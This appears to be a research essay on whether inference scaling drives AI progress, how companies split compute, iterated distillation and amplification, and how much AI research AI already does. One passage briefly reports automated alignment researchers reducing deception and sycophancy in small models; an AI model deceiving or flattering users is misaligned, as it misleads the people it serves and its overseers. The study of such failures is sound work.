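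But customers buy longer tasks as models improve. Suppose a one-hour programming job costs $10 in tokens this year and $2 next year, when a better model can also take on 20-hour jobs. If token use rises in proportion to the length of the job, as AISI found in its cybersecurity tests, a 20-hour job will cost $40. The customer's bill per job will have quadrupled, even though the price of any given job has fallen fivefold. If a programmer charges $100 an hour, the AI's cost will have fallen from 10% of the programmer's to 2%.

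Spending can also rise because customers want a better answer to the same question. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on inference. Ord's figure for the step from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7 on the same benchmark is fairly close, at 63%, although the two calculations use different methods and models.

GPQA Diamond and METR's tasks may give different impressions partly because METR's tasks vary much more in length. GPQA Diamond's questions stay the same size, so a model that uses more tokens on them is putting more effort into each one. In METR's suite, a better model can use its additional tokens to complete longer tasks. The claim that AI progress is "mostly inference" is therefore more plausible for scores on a fixed set of short questions than for the growth in time horizons.

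### How companies divide their compute

Ord wrote in October 2025 that leading AI developers already spent more on deploying their models than they had on training them. Deployment could still be a minority of their total spending, because experiments use far more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, leaving less than half for final training runs and deployment combined.

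Anthropic's compute spending followed a similar pattern in the first half of 2026. Of the $8.9 billion it spent, most went to research and development and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Comparing one company's 2024 budget with another's 2026 budget can't establish a trend, but these figures give no sign that serving customers is crowding out research.

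Spending on inference has almost certainly grown a lot, since total budgets have grown so fast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Even if inference's share of these budgets stayed constant, spending on it would triple or quadruple every year.

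AI companies also use inference for their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In the week of July 13–20, 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

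If customers use a third of all compute and AI-driven research uses 12% of the rest, together they use about 41%, which is a rough upper limit. The true figure is probably lower, because customers use less than a third and AI agents may launch training experiments as well as write tokens. The calculation also combines a six-month budget with data from a single week.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead reports use per person. Its November instalment says the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, because list prices normally include a profit margin. The September instalment describes researchers running several coding agents at once and says total use was growing faster among researchers than among OpenAI's other teams.

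Even so, $2,400 a day is small compared with the budget for chips. A thousand researchers using that much would use $600 million of AI a year at list prices. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, more than 60 times as much. This comparison combines usage at OpenAI with spending at Anthropic, and a few very heavy users could push OpenAI's average far above its median. But it suggests that AI companies could greatly expand their use of research agents before the agents' tokens became the largest item in the budget.

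Companies also usually record some inference as training. For example, writing practice solutions during reinforcement learning requires the same kind of computation as answering customers. The share of chips generating tokens at any moment could therefore be rising while the share assigned to inference stays flat. Public data can't show whether this is happening, and they don't yet show a rising share for inference as usually defined either.

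### The main route to further gains

Ord came to think that inference would be the main way to use more compute after ruling out the others. In October 2025, pretraining appeared to have stalled, and scaling up reinforcement learning was about to require much more compute. Early increases had added little to the total because they started from a tiny base, but a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten.

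Ord also made what the essay calls an educated guess that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which developers had achieved with about 100 times as much pretraining compute, would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much reinforcement learning. The abstract of Ord's preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, concludes that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require the number of reasoning tokens, and therefore the cost of using the models, to keep growing by orders of magnitude.

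This argument considers only ways to use more compute, but developers can also find better ways to use the compute they have. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

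The count covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post citing a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Anthropic thus improved its models without the enormous increases in reinforcement learning compute that Ord's exchange rate seemed to require.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, pointed out in a reply to that post that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Larger training runs could therefore still explain much of the strongest Claude models' performance.

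According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. The company also used the figure to argue that regulators should lower their training-compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which would probably bring more of its own models under regulation. This makes it less likely that Anthropic understated its compute to look good.

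Kaplan's account doesn't directly contradict Ord's decomposition. A training method that teaches a model to reason productively for 30 times as long is an algorithmic advance, but its benefits appear only when someone pays for the longer reasoning. Training totals also don't measure how many tokens a finished model uses. The cost data strengthen the evidence against inference as the main source of progress. The cost of successful work on METR's tasks did not rise relative to human cost, as it should have if progress had come mostly from companies spending more on inference.

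Compute remains important even as algorithms improve. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a great deal of it to discover and test better algorithms. A company with a fixed number of chips may therefore get more from using them for experiments than from giving its current model more inference compute.

Inference scaling can still add a lot to this progress. At 3% of human cost, a customer could spend about 30 times as much on each task before AI became as expensive as a person. At a given price, this increase is available only once, but falling prices allow further increases. For a few tasks, it makes sense to spend more than a person would cost. A company might pay far more than a researcher's salary for a proof that no researcher has found, or for a training method that makes every later model cheaper.

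## Does inference scaling slow an intelligence explosion or feed it?

If the first AI system that can match an expert researcher has to think for a very long time about every task, a company could run only a few copies of it, which would slow an intelligence explosion. But the company could also use the system's answers to train a successor that gives equally good answers quickly, which would speed one up.

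Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes two uses of inference compute. Inference-at-deployment is the compute a finished model uses to do a task for someone. Inference-during-training is the compute a developer uses to get unusually good work out of a model to train another model on.

The same increase in thinking time can use far more tokens in deployment than in training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, gives a rough example in which a model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. If the company makes every answer 100 times as long, ten billion answers will take 100 times as many tokens as pretraining did. Having the model write equally long solutions to ten million practice problems would take only a tenth as many tokens as pretraining.

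### The argument that it slows the loop

When a company finishes training a leading model, it can run the model on the same chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2024 that those chips would be enough to run millions of copies. Ord points out that if a company reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times as much inference per task, it can at first use the new model for only 1% as many tasks.

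Suppose a company's chips could run a million automated researchers, each doing as much work in a day as one person. If the system needs 100 times the inference per unit of work, the same chips can do the work of only 10,000 people. The company could also keep all million copies and run each at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so these copies would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

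High running costs would also weaken a financial feedback loop. If expert-level AI is much cheaper than human labour, its owner can make large profits and spend them on chips to run more copies. AI cost 3% as much as human labour in METR's tests, so using 100 times the inference would make it three times as expensive as a person. Ord sees an advantage in a period when human-level AI is this expensive, because safety researchers could study the systems, and policymakers could see them demonstrated, before they transformed society.

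How long this period lasts depends on how fast the inference needed for a given quality of work falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms reduce it about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats such savings as population growth for automated researchers. It uses a more precise figure from *The Price of Progress*, 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

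At 3.2-fold a year, the inference needed falls about 105-fold in four years (3.2⁴ ≈ 105). The company in the example would therefore need about four years to go from 10,000 automated researchers to a million on the same chips. In general, the wait in years is the logarithm of the total improvement factor needed divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

| Yearly fall in inference needed | Basis | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
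|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | Low end of the interval in Tadepalli | 10.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's average after adding three estimates from model training | 5 years |
| 3.2-fold | Central estimate from the prices of open-weight models | 4 years |
| 6.75-fold | High end of the interval in Tadepalli | 2.4 years |

The wait grows more slowly than the gap. At 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold gap takes two years to close and a thousandfold gap takes six.

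Chan and colleagues expect a faster change, writing that the current pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge a fully automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". They base this on the price declines of 9- to 900-fold a year that Epoch AI reported in 2025. At those rates, prices would fall 100-fold in between eight months and a little over two years. But those declines overstate the savings on a fixed stock of chips, because they partly reflect cheaper hardware and don't account for any increase in tokens per answer.

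The four-year figure has its own weaknesses. It comes from a small set of open-weight models answering GPQA Diamond science questions over about a year and a half, and months-long research projects may get cheaper at a different rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. Models below some size may also be unable to work well as agents, however developers train them.

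The calculation also depends on efficiency continuing to improve at its past pace without the growth in staff and chips that accompanied past gains. But the 10,000 automated researchers could work on efficiency themselves. If they doubled the usual pace of improvement from the start, the wait would fall from four years to two.

Companies also keep buying chips. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If one company's capacity grew that fast while the inference needed fell 3.2-fold a year, the company would reach a million automated researchers in under two years. The explosion would then depend on hardware as well as software, but the delay would be just as short.

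The argument that inference scaling would slow an intelligence explosion depends most on the assumption that the first expert-level system will need a great deal of inference. The o3 result on ARC-AGI, which cost about 1,000 times as much as a human would, shows that a first demonstration can be that expensive. But METR's cost data don't suggest a similar gap in ordinary software work.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the leading models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are getting bigger and reasoning for longer. A company that always wants the best AI researcher may therefore have to pay more for each new model, while one that needs many good researchers can wait for last year's best model to become cheap.

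### Iterated distillation and amplification

The argument that inference scaling feeds the loop relies on a method called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer first amplifies a model by giving it much more inference compute, so that it produces better work. The developer then distils this ability by training a new model to produce work of the same quality without the extra compute. The new model is a better starting point for another round.

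In 2017, Google DeepMind (in its work on AlphaGo Zero), the computer scientist Thomas Anthony and colleagues, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano independently described versions of this idea.

AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to estimate, for any board position, how likely a skilled player was to choose each move and how likely the current player was to win. The network's weights were random at first, so its initial estimates were worthless.

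Two copies of the network then played 25,000 games against each other using Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible moves and replies. The search ran the network thousands of times, using its estimates to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. The amplification came from this search, which let the program choose better moves than the network could suggest without it.

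For the distillation, DeepMind trained the network to match the moves favoured by the search and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network was stronger than the old network alone, but weaker than the old network with search. DeepMind then used it to guide the search in the next 25,000 games.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero with search was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates is about 1,160 rounds of amplification and distillation. That is one round every 50 minutes, whereas training a leading language model takes about three months.

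By the end of training, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055, roughly human professional level.

Distillation turned a random network into one that could play like a professional without looking ahead. But the final network was more than 2,000 points stronger with search than without it, and superhuman play still required a search before every move. Much of the inference compute was therefore still needed at deployment, even in the best-known success of this method. According to Forethought, the improvement also stopped when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would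 choose.

### Where the comparison with language models holds

For a language model, a long chain of reasoning would take the place of the search. A developer could let the model reason at length about many problems, keep the good answers, and train a successor to give answers of that quality with little or no reasoning. The developer could also add the good answers to the next model's pretraining data, which would help if developers are running short of high-quality text.

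Parts of this cycle already work. Reinforcement learning trains models on their own successful attempts at mathematics and coding problems. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which makes each token cheaper to generate.

In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million that December for the same score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold per year. Anthropic similarly made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Distillation may explain some of these savings, but better pretraining and other improvements also let models reach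 an answer in fewer steps.

These examples fall far short of 1,160 rounds in 40 days. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company use the full cycle successfully on language models, and that this was a reason for caution. He lists several ways it could fail: the gains might level off early, each round might require a larger model or take too long, or the engineering might take years.

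Some work also can't be compressed much. A model might learn to answer a numerical math problem in a single token, but Redwood Research observes that a model writing software must at least output the program. Distillation can shorten an automated researcher's deliberation about which experiment to run, but the researcher still has to run the experiment and read the results.

### Learning from unreliable checks

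Go has two advantages that most intellectual work lacks. The rules determine exactly what position follows from each move, so a search can look ahead without mispredicting the positions. They also determine who won each finished game, with very little computation. AlphaGo Zero could misjudge a position for thousands of games, but training on the final results would keep correcting the error.

When a language model reasons for longer about a question with no clear answer, its conclusion may be no better, or even worse, as sometimes happened on HealthBench. If the longer reasoning doesn't improve the answers, there is nothing useful to distil.

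An imperfect checker causes a further problem when the cycle repeats. Suppose a model answers 100 research questions and gets 20 right. A checker accepts all 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The developer trains a successor on the 28 accepted answers, 71% of which are right. If the successor matches that accuracy on new questions, it will get 71% of them right, up from the first model's 20%.

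In the second round, the successor gets 71 of 100 questions right. But it learned its mistakes from answers that the checker accepted, so the other 29 may all contain errors that this checker misses. If so, the checker accepts all 100 answers, the new training data are again 71% right, and progress stops. The developer would see the acceptance rate rise from 28% to 100% and might conclude that the model had become perfect.

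This example is simplified, and real errors would be more mixed. A developer could improve the checker between rounds or have people review a sample of the answers, but the loop would then move only as fast as the checker improves.

Ord suggests the cycle might still work for less clear-cut tasks. A company could generate many essays, edit them intensively, assess them for originality, insight and accuracy, and train on the best. This depends on whether the assessor can recognise insight more reliably than the writer can produce it. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord stressed that reinforcement learning is limited to abilities with verifiable rewards that companies care enough about to train. He therefore thought benchmark scores had become less representative of what models can do elsewhere.

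AI research is better suited to this method than most fields. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, while progress in biology may have to wait for slower and noisier feedback from the real world. But the choice of research questions is as hard to check here as it is for inference scaling in general, so a company could end up with superhuman AI programmers that still depend on people for research judgement.

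### How many automated researchers could today's chips run?

A company that serves many customers already owns the chips to run a large automated workforce. It could switch some of those chips from serving customers to research as soon as it had a good enough model.

The best-known calculation is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. From this and ChatGPT's usage, it estimated that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day.

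The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI tried two methods:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers.
- GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. This implies 2.4 to 24 million workers.

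Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older approach, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

Chan and colleagues applied a similar method to AI research. They assumed that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives about 20 million researchers, and they allow for a range of 2 to 200 million. From this they conclude that one developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

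These estimates measure how much AI work the chips could produce if the AI were good enough. Epoch AI counts only tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's models. A model can write 500,000 tokens in a day and still fail at the task, so the benchmark doesn't show how many tokens an expert-level system would need. Both estimates also count all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the capacity it needs to serve customers.

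Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions whether a company would use a training cluster to run millions of copies of a model as AI researchers. It forecasts that most new computing capacity will serve customers, whose payments have to cover the cost of research. A company that diverted too many chips from customers would lose the income that pays for its next chips. The copies would also compete with experiments for computing power.

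If a company uses only a tenth of this capacity and each researcher needs 100 times the inference, it can run a thousandth as many researchers.

| Starting estimate | All inference capacity, today's running cost | All capacity, 100 times the inference | A tenth of capacity, 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, central | 20 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Epoch AI, central | 7 million | 70,000 | 7,000 |
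| Epoch AI, low end | 400,000 | 4,000 | 400 |

Epoch AI put the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. On both central estimates, a company that used only a tenth of its capacity and faced a hundredfold penalty would still have an automated workforce of about that size or larger. On the low estimate, the automated researchers would be a modest addition to the human staff. The estimates are based on OpenAI's chips in 2025, and capacity has grown a lot since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the data centres the industry was building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

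Losing 99% of the workforce would also reduce progress by less than 99%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems have to be solved in order. If research output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundredth of the workforce would still produce a tenth of the output. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining it. That difficulty weakens the case for an explosion, but it also makes having fewer copies matter less.

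The same reasoning affects how a company should use its chips. Redwood Research guesses that, on tasks that are easy to check, using eight times as much inference might double the length of task a model can do. The company would then have an eighth as many AI researchers, each able to handle projects twice as long. This would be worthwhile for projects that only the longer-thinking model can finish, but not for work that divides easily into small pieces.

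### What decides which effect wins

The outcome depends on whether the inference needed per unit of research rises faster than developers can reduce it. Suppose that, without efficiency gains, each new model would need three times as much inference per unit of work as the last. If distillation and other efficiency gains cut that requirement threefold each generation, the number of automated researchers stays the same while their quality improves. If the gains are sixfold, the number doubles each generation. If they are only twofold, it shrinks by a third each generation, leaving 13% after five.

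METR's cost data suggest that the savings have kept up so far on software tasks with automatic tests. There is no comparable evidence for research judgement, where distillation is also least likely to work. Inference scaling is therefore likely to feed the loop in programming and similar work, and to slow it where a model needs very long thinking to reach expert quality and nobody can check the results easily enough to train a successor on them.

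Even then, the slowdown would probably be temporary. A hundredfold penalty would hold back research for many years only if efficiency improved slowly and the number of researchers the chips can support were near the low end of the estimates. With central values for both, the company would start with a workforce comparable to the industry's present staff and could expand it about threefold a year without buying more chips.

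Outsiders might struggle to tell which effect was stronger. A company could charge very high prices for its best model, which would suggest slow progress, while using the same model internally to train a much cheaper successor. Ord warns that inference-during-training could let companies make their leading models substantially more intelligent without outsiders knowing.

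## How much AI research AI already does

The first premise of the argument is that AI does a large and growing share of AI research. AI companies have begun to publish figures on this, but they count different things, such as lines of code, finished tasks, or work that an AI led. The share depends heavily on the measure. At Anthropic, Claude accounted for over 90% of the code in September 2026, but led only 26% of research and development work in August.

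### Code and leadership at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May into its production codebase, the software the company runs. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits, according to the technology site VibeCodeHQ. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions for September above 90%.

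These percentages count lines of code by who wrote them, regardless of who had the idea. If an engineer spends a morning working out how a program should behave, describes it to Claude in a paragraph and checks the 500 lines Claude writes, all 500 count as Claude's. A two-line correction to a training method also counts for much less than a 1,000-line charting tool, even if the correction matters more.

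Claude's share of the code could be high even if it had taken over none of the work people used to do. If engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added nine times that amount, Claude's share would be 90%. According to the October filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Much of this is probably code that nobody would have paid a person to write.

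In June, Anthropic reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as engineers did between 2021 and 2025, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain, according to TokenFeed, a news site. In a March poll of 130 staff, the median estimate was that Claude let people produce about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true number is somewhat lower.

The 26% figure comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude led under human supervision. The share had been under 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to the first premise because leading work includes deciding what to do next. However, Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may be too generous or too strict about what counts as leading. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure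 but could hardly explain such a large rise in six months.

### Tasks completed without help at OpenAI

OpenAI studies the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier judges from the records whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. The success rates cover only tasks with a clear outcome.

Agents succeeded at tasks of two to four hours without human help 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models and serve them to users.

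OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed the tasks they assign to agents, which could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents are good at and stopped assigning the others, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Whether delegating a task to an AI agent saves time depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. Delegating then saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than one time in six.

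| Agent's success rate | Where OpenAI found this rate | Researcher's average time per three-hour task | Speed-up on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 2.8 hours | 1.07-fold |
| 25% | Code for running and serving models | 2.75 hours | 1.09-fold |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 2.1 hours | 1.4-fold |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1.1 hours | 2.7-fold |

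In this example, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% turns a negligible gain into a substantial one. Real failures may do less damage, because a researcher can often correct an agent partway through or reuse some of its work. They may do more damage if nobody notices the mistake.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important, because over the preceding six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

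OpenAI also compares how long its agents run with how long its staff work. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Agents therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the combined hours, but their share of the research could be higher or lower, because an hour of agent time counts the same whether the agent does a week of human work or makes no progress.

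OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every category between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring have since grown notably. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

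The agents have taken over much of the building and troubleshooting, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output. Token counts understate the importance of planning, since a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

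### METR's time horizons

Each company's figures depend on which tasks its staff delegate. METR instead gives the same tasks to different models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

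The growth rate is more certain than the 27 hours. METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person, sometimes from only a few attempts and sometimes when no person has finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, carried this uncertainty through METR's calculations, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the true value of a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

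The post also found that METR's method may make AI look weaker than it is. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task, but when people give up, that is evidence that the task takes longer. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.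 This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the recent growth, because the leading models passed 30 minutes long ago.

Even if the 27-hour horizon is accurate, it doesn't mean a company can delegate every task of up to 27 hours. The measure requires success only half the time, and some research tasks are worth automating only if the AI almost never fails, particularly when nobody can easily check the result. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human work that remains, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out.

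Outside testers also often work under tight limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to judge how the model might affect AI research. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Shorter horizons in everyday work

OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a time horizon of about two hours in everyday research, less than a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

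Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap for an 80% success rate. Naam estimated the models' horizons on METR's tests from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the most capable models available on September 1, the same method gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

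The 133-fold ratio overstates the disagreement, because it compares the best models available with whatever OpenAI's staff were using. Both ratios also depend on converting an index score into a time horizon, which may not work well for the newest models. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth were impossible, no agent could exceed an 80% success rate, even on very short tasks.

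OpenAI's figures give another clue about the gap. If agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, making a task about 30 times as long cuts the success rate by slightly more than half. This fairly gentle decline suggests that agents fail many of the short tasks for reasons other than length. For example, a researcher's request may leave out something any colleague would know, or the agent may lack access to a system it needs. METR's task descriptions have to contain everything a stranger would need, so its tests largely avoid such failures.

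METR's benchmark and OpenAI's office data therefore measure different abilities, both of which matter for AI research. The benchmark is better evidence of what models can do on a well-specified problem, while the office data is better evidence of how much work a company can hand over today. Some of the gap may close without better models, as companies learn to give agents more background information and the right access.

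The results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) are consistent with the office data. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks resemble only part of the work at an AI company.

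### Solving a set problem and choosing one

Automated researchers have done best on problems that someone has already defined and found a way to score. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they targeted, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

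This is research and not just coding, because the agents had to come up with methods that worked. But people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, and experiments on small models take little compute. Extra inference compute helps most under these conditions. The result doesn't show whether the agents could have identified the ten failures themselves.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on smaller decisions within a project by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a meaningful improvement because day-to-day research consists largely of such decisions. Still, the researcher had already chosen the project and brought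 it to the point where Claude took over.

Judging whole projects seems harder for models. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton released *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and chooses the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

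With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points in either direction. The 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results don't show that newer models have become worse. But they give no sign of improvement either, although models were improving quickly over that period at almost everything with a checkable answer. Experts disagree with each other about research proposals, as the 77% suggests, so a model could in principle have good judgement that differs from theirs.

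METR's November update also included tasks of this kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results may soon be out of date.

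The evidence for the first premise is strong for programming, optimisation and experiments with a clear score, but weak for deciding what to study. A company needs only a few people to choose its research questions, so AI could do most of the work, measured in hours, while people still made most of the important decisions.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose AI instantly does the work that takes up 90% of a research project's time, and the remaining 10% takes people as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes ten, so output rises at most tenfold. Making the AI smarter or faster at its 90% would not help. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which comes from studying how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If AI removes a fraction f of the total time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f).

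The gain is smaller if AI does the easy tasks first. Suppose a project consists of 90 easy tasks of four hours each and ten hard ones of 24 hours each, or 600 hours in all. If AI does the easy tasks instantly, it has done 90% of the tasks, but 240 hours of work remain, so the project goes only 2.5 times as fast. If people also spend an hour checking each of the AI's 90 tasks, 330 hours remain and the speed-up falls to about 1.8.

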